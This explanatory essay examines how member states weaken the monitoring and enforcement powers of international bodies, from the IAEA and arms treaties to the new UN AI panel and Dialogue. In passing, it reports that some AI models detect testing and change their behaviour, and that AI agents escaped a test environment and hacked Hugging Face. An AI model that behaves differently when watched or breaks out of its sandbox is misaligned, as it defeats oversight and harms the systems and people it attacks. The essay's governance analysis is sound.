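# How states weaken the monitoring and enforcement powers of international AI bodies while taking part in them

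## What a monitoring body needs in order to work

International oversight bodies check whether states keep their commitments to one another, such as to build no nuclear weapons, destroy chemical weapons or report disease outbreaks. Those same states set the bodies' powers, fund them, vote on their councils and, in practice, decide whether inspectors can enter a site. A government that dislikes oversight can therefore join a body, rather than stay out, and then keep it from learning much or from acting on what it learns.

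Weakening from within means anything a participating state does that reduces an international body's power to monitor or enforce. The definition ignores motive because intentions usually leave no record, unlike votes, unpaid dues and refused visas. A state may also have a legitimate reason, such as a real military secret or shortage of money, for a step that severely limits what inspectors can do. The problem has reached artificial intelligence (AI), where governments have begun to set up international bodies and some researchers want such bodies to carry out inspections.

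Monitoring means collecting information about what states or companies do. Verification means using that information to judge whether a state keeps a commitment. Enforcement means imposing any consequence that follows a finding of breach, from loss of rights to sanctions. For example, an analyst monitors a reactor by photographing it from a satellite, a colleague verifies the state's declaration by comparing it with the photograph, and a council then enforces the commitment by cutting off technical aid.

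To do all of this, a body needs a mandate, a decision rule, access to information, a secretariat, a finding and a consequence, roughly in that order. If one part fails, the others can be useless. For example, inspectors with full access achieve little if the council will not act on their report, and if they are kept out, the council has no report to vote on. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has all six parts. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) calls it the most frequently cited model for international AI governance.

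### The mandate and the decision rule

A mandate is the text that says what a body may do, on which subjects and for how long. The Statute of the IAEA, its founding treaty, authorises it to apply safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material is not used for military purposes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept those checks. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for agreements with individual states and sets out the details. Under it, safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, solely to verify that none of it goes into nuclear explosives, so they do not extend to missile work.

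The template also contains a national security exemption, a clause that lets a state keep activities or sites outside the agreement on security grounds. A state may take material out of safeguards for a military use that would not break its other promises, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. It must keep the agency informed of the total quantity, but the agency has no say over the military activity and no right to classified information about it.

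The decision rule governs how member states act together in the governing council, the organ of member states that takes a body's decisions. The IAEA's council is the 35-seat Board of Governors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the seats are filled: 13 go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and 22 go to countries elected by the full membership. Each country on the Board has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting decides most questions.

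Many international bodies work instead under a consensus rule, where a decision passes only if no member present formally objects. Under the opposite arrangement, reverse consensus, a decision passes unless every member objects. In September 2026, the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Under a consensus rule, any one of those three could have blocked the resolution. The first complaint from Iran's mission in Vienna was that the resolution lacked consensus.

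### Access and the secretariat

Ordinarily, the inspected state keeps accounts of the nuclear material each plant receives, produces, ships and loses, and declares the figures to the agency. The agency checks those accounts with its own measurements, seals, cameras and visits. For each accounting area, it calculates how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is. The aim under the IAEA template is "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities, in the hope that the risk of early discovery will deter a state from trying.

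On paper the inspectors' rights look sweeping. The Statute promises them "access at all times to all places and data" that they need for the accounting. The template is more cautious:

- The state must consent to each inspector by name and may object later to one it has already accepted, though the Board can take up repeated refusals.
- The agency may ask only for the minimum of information that its task requires.
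- Inspectors may have to read especially sensitive designs on the state's own premises and leave them there.

It is reasonable for states to want limits on inspection, because companies have trade secrets and governments have military ones. Few states would sign without some protection for them. In arms control, the compromise is called managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the commitment. But a state can also use these limits to slow inspectors down. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access, but it is voluntary, and Rost points out that the states of most concern can decline it.

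Inspectors cannot keep account of nuclear material without access to the sites that hold it. They had been shut out of Iran's key nuclear facilities since the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, and in November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it could not rule out diversion of declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

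Checking is the job of a body's secretariat, the permanent staff who carry out its work under a director-general or equivalent. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites. Its Statute bars staff from taking instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them. The Statute also requires the agency to keep its permanent staff "to a minimum", and members that want to limit spending can cite that phrase.

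A monitoring body needs enough money to pay inspectors, because without them it cannot use its right of entry. Funding comes as assessed contributions, which members owe by law on an agreed scale, and voluntary contributions, which donors choose to give, often for a purpose they name. The IAEA's safeguards costs fall under its assessed budget, and a member that owes two full years of dues loses its vote unless the other members let it keep voting. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, so a little over a third of those voting can block an increase.

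### The finding and the consequence

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt 2009), by a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, sets out what should happen when inspectors find non-compliance. The inspectors should report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board should then make a formal finding, call on the state to remedy the non-compliance, and report it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

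The work is largely technical until a case reaches the Board, which then makes a political choice. In 2004 and 2005 the secretariat reported that South Korea and Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. South Korea's undeclared activities included enriching uranium and separating plutonium. The Board made no finding against either state. Its chairman summed up the discussion and encouraged both to keep cooperating. There was some case for leniency towards South Korea, which had come forward itself and whose experiments were on a laboratory scale. Goldschmidt nevertheless regards both cases as effectively non-compliance, thinks politics played a part in the South Korean decision, and notes that Iran later exploited the inconsistency to defend itself. Formal findings of non-compliance are rare. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP (2022), counted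 six in the agency's whole history.

The Board also decides when to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, because the Statute requires the report but sets no deadline. It found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 and referred the case on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months later. Delay can be useful. In November 2003 the Board held back from referring Iran largely because Iran had just agreed to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol.

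Under the IAEA template, a state that obstructs inspectors can still face a finding against it if enough Board members vote for one. The Board may act if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no material went into a weapon, without having to prove that any did. The resolution of June 2025 used that phrase, according to extracts printed in the Saudi Gazette. For some breaches, a monitoring body also needs the power of attribution, which is the power to make an official finding of who committed the breach. After a gas attack, for example, the first dispute is over who carried it out.

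The IAEA can impose few penalties itself. It can cut off assistance and ask for the return of material it supplied, and its members can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote. The Security Council decides on heavier penalties. It can impose sanctions or authorise force, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto. Referral to the Council does not always lead to punishment. When Libya gave up its secret weapons programme, the IAEA's Board reported the matter to the Council in 2004 "for information purposes only", and the Council welcomed Libya's cooperation.

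In Iran's case, enforcement has stalled because members of the Security Council disagree about whether UN sanctions still apply. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to bring back older UN sanctions. Russia and China dispute that the move was lawful and hold that the sanctions ended that October, when the deal expired on schedule. By September 2026 the committee that oversees the sanctions had not met in the year since the Council revived it, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, and the dispute had also held up the appointment of its supporting experts. On 17 September, ten days before the experts' mandate was due to expire, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution to extend the monitoring, which had 11 votes in favour (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China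 veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*).

A lapse is the end of a mandate or a post because members did not agree to renew or fill it. Russia and China read the law as making the committee illegitimate. Whether or not they are right, they kept it from sitting, so it does no monitoring.

### Refusal, withdrawal and cheating

A reluctant state can also openly refuse to accept a commitment or withdraw from one it has accepted, and these do different damage. The United Kingdom and the United States, for example, publicly declined to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003 under a clause that lets any party leave on 90 days' notice, and the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, when IAEA reports still showed Iran complying.

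Secret cheating means breaking the commitment itself and hiding the breach. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention but developed biological weapons anyway, until defectors exposed the programme. As Wasil and colleagues note, the treaty has no formal inspection process, so Moscow had no inspectors to obstruct.

A state can weaken a body from within without breaking any rules. It can vote no, pay late, object to an inspector, or try to move a subject to another body whose rules or members suit it better (forum shifting). Meanwhile, it keeps its seat and a say in how the body responds. A state that cheats also has good reason to use these tactics, but their use doesn't prove cheating.

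Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. The United States then revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits on warheads, but neither could check the other's compliance in the ways the treaty set out.

### Why AI is harder to inspect

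The international bodies that now deal with AI mainly study, discuss and coordinate. The UN has a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and a network of national AI safety institutes, launched in Seoul in May 2024, was meant to coordinate the testing of models across borders. This work requires expertise and goodwill more than a right to inspect. Even national bodies often lack that right. According to Rost, the UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models only when companies agree, and can neither compel disclosure nor block a release. The European Union comes closer to combining monitoring with enforcement, since its AI Act allows authorities to withdraw non-compliant systems from the market. But that power applies more to companies than to governments, and it relies on national enforcement agencies that most member states had not yet equipped when Rost assessed them.

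Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" would add inspectors, but those inspectors could not account for trained models the way the IAEA accounts for uranium. Nuclear accounting works because when someone removes uranium from a plant, the remaining stock no longer matches the records. A trained AI model is a file that can be copied without removing the original, so an inspector who finds every declared model in place learns nothing about copies elsewhere.

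Judging what a model can do is harder still. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of fissile material. Rost argues that AI testers can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and that some models can tell when they are being tested (with up to 80 per cent accuracy in research Rost cites) and change their behaviour. Rost concludes that an inspector of capabilities must be as capable as the thing inspected. An international secretariat would have to compete with the companies it inspects to hire such people.

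Nuclear inspectors cannot prove that a country has no secret nuclear programme, just as AI evaluators cannot prove that a model lacks a capability. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. Nuclear inspectors can account for the material a country declares, but a model's capabilities cannot be inventoried in the same way. Some checks on AI, however, do not require inspectors to match the model's abilities. Compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models, is physical, bulky and countable, and an inspector can count chips without understanding the model that runs on them. The count gives an upper limit on how much computing a state could have done at its declared sites, though it does not show what the chips were computing.

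## Why a state joins a body and keeps it weak

A government that worries about both inspection and its reputation may prefer joining a weak body to joining a strong one or staying out, even if it has nothing to hide.

### The choice in numbers

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let b be the benefit a state gets if every member fully keeps the commitment, c the loss it suffers from full exposure and constraint, and r the harm from being blamed for staying out. The body's strength, s, runs from 0 (no powers) to 1 (all the powers it needs). A state that refuses to join gets −r. A state that joins gets s(b − c), because a stronger body brings more of both the benefit and the loss.

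Suppose b is 4 and r is 3. The table compares a state for which c is 10 with one for which c is 3.

| Choice | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | −3 | −3 |
| Join a strong body (s = 1) | −6 | 1 |
| Join a weak body (s = 0.2) | −1.2 | 0.2 |

The first state loses under every option, but it loses least by joining the weak body. It will join any body with a strength below 0.5, because above that level membership hurts it more than the blame for staying out. The second state does best in the strong body and should vote to keep it strong.

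If r, the blame for staying out, rose from 3 to 7, the first state would join even a full-strength body. Unlike the second state, though, it would still gain from every cut in the body's powers. Pressure to sign can therefore bring in members that want the body to do very little. To change how such a state votes, the others have to lower c or raise b.

The example treats a body's strength as a single number, although a state may welcome inspectors and dislike sanctions. Under the formula, the first state's ideal body has no powers, but joining an obviously powerless body would probably not protect a state from blame. The formula also reduces the benefits and drawbacks of membership in the same proportion, while some inspection techniques can reduce exposure and give up little of the benefit.

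### Opponents who help write the rules

In 1989, the political scientist Terry Moe explained how American agencies end up with design weaknesses. A law that creates an agency usually needs the support, or at least the acquiescence, of people who would prefer no agency. Even if these opponents cannot stop the law, they can bargain over the agency's structure, and they have every reason to ask for features that will make it fail. American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective", Moe wrote, as quoted in Wikisum's student notes, *Moe*.

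Opponents have even more leverage over an international body, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, while a legislature can bind a minority it has outvoted. Supporters who want a reluctant power to join must offer terms it will accept. The IAEA template, for example, lets a state object to individual inspectors. Readers can't tell from the text whether such a clause came from an opponent's bargaining or from ordinary caution.

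Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, argues instead that states tend not to design international organisations to fail. She puts much of the blame for failure on secretariats that cannot attract talented staff or act on their own authority. But she also argues that founding decisions, such as where to put the secretariat, can shape how well an organisation works decades later, and member states make those decisions. A state that opposes a body therefore need not plan its collapse. It may be enough to win a concession on the secretariat's independence that weakens the body over time.

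### Agreements that ask for little

States keep most of their international agreements. In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded from this record that enforcement matters little. They argued that most breaches come from ambiguous texts, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that a government cannot control. They recommended consultation, technical help and more openness, with almost no punishment.

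Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but doubt that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends concerts in two districts and hears equally few mistakes in both, although the orchestras in her own district now rehearse 75 per cent less. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

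Downs and his co-authors define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishments, and they show why with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The countries agree to equal cuts, and if one cheats, the other raises its own tariffs again for a set number of periods. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent. But even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but if the reasoning is right, a state that keeps enforcement weak also limits how much the members can safely promise one another.

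Some well-known treaties fit this account. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The second, in 1979, allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them.

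The arms treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s fit this argument less well, since they required deep cuts but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues concede this, but they suspect that the cuts owed more to the collapse of the Soviet system than to the treaties. That explanation suits the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons better than the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Moscow signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. They also admit that nobody can directly observe how tempted a state is to cheat, so the dispute with the Chayes school is hard to settle.

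A good compliance record is poor evidence that a body is strong. An AI agreement that only required companies to publish safety policies they already publish would probably have an excellent compliance record. States can also reach such an agreement in good faith, because it was all they could agree on.

### How often states leave

Unhappy members rarely leave international organisations. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) found 488 exits since 1914 across 198 countries and 534 organisations. They counted only formal organisations that have a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. About a fifth of the exits were suspensions imposed by other members. The rest were withdrawals, 387 of them between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. Because the data come mainly from news reports, they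 may miss some quiet departures from obscure bodies.

By some calculations, states carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to withdraw, and about half of those that leave come back. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas regard withdrawal as a last resort for a state that has tried to get its way inside the body through votes, money, leadership posts and diplomacy. States can also threaten to leave in order to bargain. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for itself and stayed.

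Countries are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than those without it. This does not rule out the idea that states fear strong bodies, because the states most hostile to enforcement may never have joined the toughest organisations, or may have joined and weakened their enforcement from inside, and neither would appear in a count of departures.

Large states also seem to stay where they have the most control. In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, only a handful of them formal intergovernmental organisations. It stayed in the United Nations, where it has a veto on the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes.

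A hostile member can do more damage by staying than by leaving. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally end an organisation, though their later work finds a higher risk when founding members leave. They also suggest that the American withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) may have helped the remaining members agree on a pandemic treaty, though nobody can check what would have happened had the Americans stayed. The WHO also lost American money and expertise.

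An organisation's survival does not show that it works. Gray classified international economic organisations from 1950 onwards that had, at some point, a physical secretariat, a budget and permanent staff. About 52 per cent were alive, meaning that they met at least once a year and made some progress towards their goals. Nearly 38 per cent were "zombies", which kept their offices open and operated fairly regularly but achieved less than expected. The remaining 10 per cent or so were dead, which meant they existed in name but never met and had no visible activity. *Death of international organizations* put the share that had died at more than a third, but it covers intergovernmental organisations of all kinds from 1815 to 2015.

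Gray explains zombie organisations mostly by their staff and autonomy. Her figures do not show that members sabotaged these organisations, and her sample contains no arms control bodies. But members' conduct clearly mattered in some cases. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organisation, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn in the presidency. A summit in 2001 collapsed after Morocco's foreign minister stayed away.

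In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) advises reformers to find out whether a stagnant organisation lacks political support or capable staff, since the remedies differ. She adds that a stagnant one may still be worth keeping because it preserves legal authority and experience that members can use when politics change.

### When inspection is a security risk

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why c in the payoff example can be high even for a state that would keep its promises. Inspectors who check a military base for banned missiles also learn where the gates are, how many troops guard it and what other weapons it holds. The inspecting side could use this information in a war.

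Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. A deal between them has to meet a transparency requirement, which is that monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by keeping the deal, which is the most the monitoring state can offer to reward compliance. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with new weapons than under punishment, k is what arming costs, and δ discounts the future. The expression in square brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered, since a successful attempt is also discovered. The left side is what a cheating state expects to lose, and the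 right side is what it expects to gain. If new weapons would arrive quickly or make a large difference, τ has to be higher.

The deal must also be safe for the inspected state. As τ rises, the monitoring state learns more that it could use in a war, and at some level it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the lowest τ that deters cheating is no higher than the highest τ that is safe for the inspected state. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This result assumes that inspectors with enough access can detect any cheating, which is reasonable for missiles but doubtful for the capabilities of AI models.

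The conflict between the two requirements is worst when the inspected item is small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods or close to other secrets. It is milder where the press is free and civilian firms own the sites. For AI chips, the conflict could be severe or mild. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, warns that states may refuse to let anyone track chips in sensitive military data centres or inspect classified research. The difficulty arises even if a state has no secret AI programme, because its rivals would still want to confirm that.

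Iraq shows how serious this problem can be. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had to verify that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had good reason to visit Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question his Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also guarded him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.

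Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Senior American officials took its refusals of inspections as a sign of guilt, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that fear for the regime's safety could also explain them. The officials' suspicion was understandable, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it planned to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not threatened the regime's security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is hard to prove, but captured recordings of Saddam's meetings show his officials discussing inspections as a danger to the regime.

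An international body's inspectors could see everything and report only whether the state had complied. This helps only if the state believes they will keep the rest to themselves, and Iraq had good grounds for doubt. Better technology may not solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can help both to monitor an agreement and to gather military intelligence.

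### Other honest objections

States also worry that inspectors will learn industrial secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American plants, where they might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. They decided that they could not accept their own proposal. AI developers have a similar but sharper worry, because a thief who copied a private company's model weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the finished product. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

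Some states object that the rules restrict them more than they restrict others. Under the NPT, five states keep their nuclear weapons while the other members accept inspections. After the First World War, the Allies supervised Germany's disarmament closely, but Britain later resisted similar inspections of its own forces. Enforcement can be unequal too. The Chayes school pointed out that only major powers can impose sanctions on their own, and that sanctions work best against weak countries. A small state may therefore vote against enforcement powers because it expects them to be used against it.

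Cost is sometimes the real reason. Canada left three international organisations, including the UN's tourism body, after an austerity budget in the early 2010s. But cost is a fairly weak argument against arms inspections. Coe and Vaynman regard it as typically negligible compared with the cost of an arms race or a war.

Elected governments must also answer to voters for decisions made by international officials whom voters cannot remove. The United States has made a related complaint, accusing the World Trade Organization's appeal judges of exceeding their powers. Politicians can exploit this concern, and some find that talk of leaving appeals to certain voters. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between populism or nationalism and actual withdrawals, so fierce speeches about sovereignty are a poor guide to whether a government will leave.

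### Telling obstruction from sincere objection

A vote against inspection suggests that a government expects to lose more from it (c in the example) than it gains (b), but not what it expects to lose. For one government the cost may be the risk of espionage, and for another the loss of a banned weapons programme. Both will ask for notice before visits and keep inspectors away from the same buildings. A single government can also have several motives. In the 1980s the Soviet military opposed missile inspections on security grounds, but the political leadership concluded that the generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

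Internal records are the best evidence of motive. British Cabinet papers show that Britain resisted arms inspections between the wars partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. France relied on a British guarantee against Germany, and ministers feared it would stop believing in that guarantee if inspectors revealed "the bareness of the cupboard". But governments usually keep such papers closed for decades, and the world heard Saddam's tapes only after a war. Officials may also write them with future readers in mind.

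A government's counter-proposals give earlier evidence of why it objects to inspections. If it objects only to espionage, it has a reason to suggest another way to give inspectors the assurance they need. In 1986 the United States moved towards more limited missile inspections, and it later proposed intrusive checks at a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise banned missiles without revealing the design of others. A counter-proposal is much less reassuring if it would give inspectors little chance of catching a cheat. But silence is weak evidence of bad faith, because an honest government may be unable to explain itself. Britain could not tell other countries that its stocks were low, because it was relying on them not knowing.

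A state's response once others have met its objection is often the best evidence of whether the objection was sincere. In the example, better safeguards might cut c from 10 to 3, and a sincere objector should then support a strong body. This is roughly what happened with the missile treaty, which Moscow and Washington signed in 1987 after both came to see the revised inspections as safe enough. If a state responds to each concession with a new and unrelated objection, it is more reasonable to suspect its motives. Even then, it may have had several real objections from the start, or it may not trust the safeguards offered.

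Signing an agreement does not prove good faith either, since a government may sign because it has no objection left or because it expects to get away with cheating. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s had no inspections, because the great powers thought that spies and newspapers would reveal any large warship under construction. Coe and Vaynman count the treaty as a success, since it held down spending on big ships for over a decade. Downs and colleagues stress that Japan broke the rules often and in secret, that the United States failed to detect most of these violations, and that two American aircraft carriers were also about 3,000 tons over the limit.

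Meeting a state's objection and seeing how the state responds takes time, and with AI that delay could be harmful. Barnett classes a refusal of international verification as reversible, since a government can change its mind. But he says a refusal could lead directly to the development of catastrophically dangerous AI models, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse.

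## Writing a narrow mandate

A state that wants a weak body does best to act while the mandate is being drafted. It can ask the other negotiators to leave a subject out, bar the body from recommending policy, make participation voluntary, or add a sentence that denies the secretariat any authority over members. The state then has little need to obstruct inspections later, because the body will have no right to conduct them. These limits tend to last because widening a mandate usually takes a new agreement, and the state can withhold its consent.

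### The UN panel and Dialogue, clause by clause

In September 2024 UN members promised in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting about how to govern it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, created both. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners once a year for up to two days.

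The preamble limits the activities of both bodies to "the non-military domain", but the same model can look for software flaws for a bank or an army, and one data centre can serve both. The resolution does not define military use or assign anyone to decide what counts. It also has no equivalent of the IAEA template's duty to report the total quantity of nuclear material withdrawn for military use. These gaps matter little for a panel that reads published research, but if governments later built an inspectorate on the same terms, a state could hide a training run from inspectors by calling it military.

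Paragraph 1 allows the panel one annual summary report, plus thematic briefs, and requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore warn that safeguards are falling behind AI's capabilities, but it cannot tell governments which safeguards to require. It gave such a warning in a preliminary report in the summer of 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, works under much the same rule, yet its reports have strongly influenced climate negotiations. Governments may more readily accept unwelcome findings that come without instructions.

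The same paragraph contains a tighter limit. The panel makes its assessments by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so it has no right to test a model, visit a data centre or obtain a company's records. It can still do useful work. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the panel published an account of how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But if OpenAI had withheld the relevant records, the panel could not have made the company hand them over.

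Under paragraph 10, the Secretary-General must support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates". Paragraph 11 encourages voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, provided the contributions are public. Neither provides new assessed funding, so the panel depends on the staff of UN offices that face budget pressure themselves.

The Dialogue's regular output is a summary written by its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The summary is their own text and does not commit governments to anything. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must also hold consultations among governments to "agree on common understandings" about priorities. Those understandings will inform a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly "may" decide whether the terms of both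 bodies continue. The resolution does not oblige states to attend the Dialogue, supply information or respond to the panel's findings.

### What changed between the drafts

The second, third and fourth draft revisions of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) show how some of these clauses developed over the summer.

| Subject | Revision 2 (June) | Revision 3 (June) | Revision 4 (17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
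|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Only the Compact described as non-military | Resolution "focuses on" non-military AI | Activities of both bodies limited to non-military AI | As in revision 4 |
| Outcome | Chapter on AI in the review of the Compact | Separate resolution on AI governance | Negotiated declaration | Consultations on common understandings |
| Future of both bodies | "Shall be reviewed" | Continuation "may be considered and decided" | As in revision 3 | Almost as in revision 3 |
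| Experts' conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Governments' nominations | Due consideration | Due consideration | No mention | Due consideration |

The Compact already applied only to the non-military domain, as the second revision noted. Under that revision, a bold panel might still have argued that nothing stopped it from studying military AI. The third revision made that argument difficult, and the fourth ruled it out by naming the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. Since the later wording spelled out a limit that governments had accepted in 2024, it is not clear that the panel lost anything.

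The loss is easier to see in the planned outcome, which became more ambitious and then less so. The third revision provided for a General Assembly resolution devoted to AI governance. The fourth replaced this with negotiations on a declaration, and the adopted text replaced the negotiations with consultations. Even the most ambitious version would not have been binding, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. But a negotiation normally produces an agreed document that governments can later cite to one another, whereas a consultation can produce very little in writing.

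Other changes helped the panel. The rule on conflicts of interest, at first only encouraged, became mandatory, and the third revision gave the panel the right to set up working groups and consult outside experts. The fourth revision dropped the "due consideration" for government nominees, but the adopted text restored it, giving governments slightly more influence over who sits on the panel.

The drafts do not record which states asked for which changes. Countries with large military AI programmes had an obvious interest in the military limit, but that does not show that they requested it. No state called for a vote on the final text, and *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents the consensus as a sign of broad support. But negotiators who want a text that nobody will oppose have a good reason to remove whatever the most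 reluctant government dislikes, and nobody can tell from the record which government that was.

The choice of experts gave governments another chance to object. The Secretary-General had to recommend 40 experts, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, but only the Assembly could appoint them. It did so by a vote in 2026. The second revision had specified a "closed list", but the phrase does not appear in the later versions.

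### What the first Dialogue produced

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It closed with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and the panel presented the report it had worked on for three months. Participants asked for a move from abstract ethics to concrete action, but the mandate gave them no way to take such action together.

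Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, describes a polite consensus that hid a disagreement about what AI governance is for. American and Chinese representatives attended, but Komaitis found both strikingly reluctant to engage with collective commitments. The priorities of governments in general also help explain the narrow mandate. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. Many governments seem to have wanted access to the technology more than a body to oversee it, and a narrow mandate suited them well enough.

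Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said the same week at a separate AI summit in Geneva that agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). That summit launched a commission of heads of state, UN leaders and technology executives to widen access to AI and build trust in it. The commission has no regulatory role either. The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027 (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*).

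### Security exemptions and powerless secretariats

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy. But under Article 3 a party "shall not be required to apply" it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

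National security covers more than military affairs. A civilian intelligence agency's use of AI to sort through intercepted messages could fall within the UN panel's subject but outside the duties of the European convention. A party to the convention does not have to tell the others when it relies on the exemption, so they may never find out. A national court might enforce the condition about international law, but the convention itself relies on a conference of the parties and periodic reports that each government writes about itself. These are a poor way to find out whether a government has called an ordinary police system a matter of national security.

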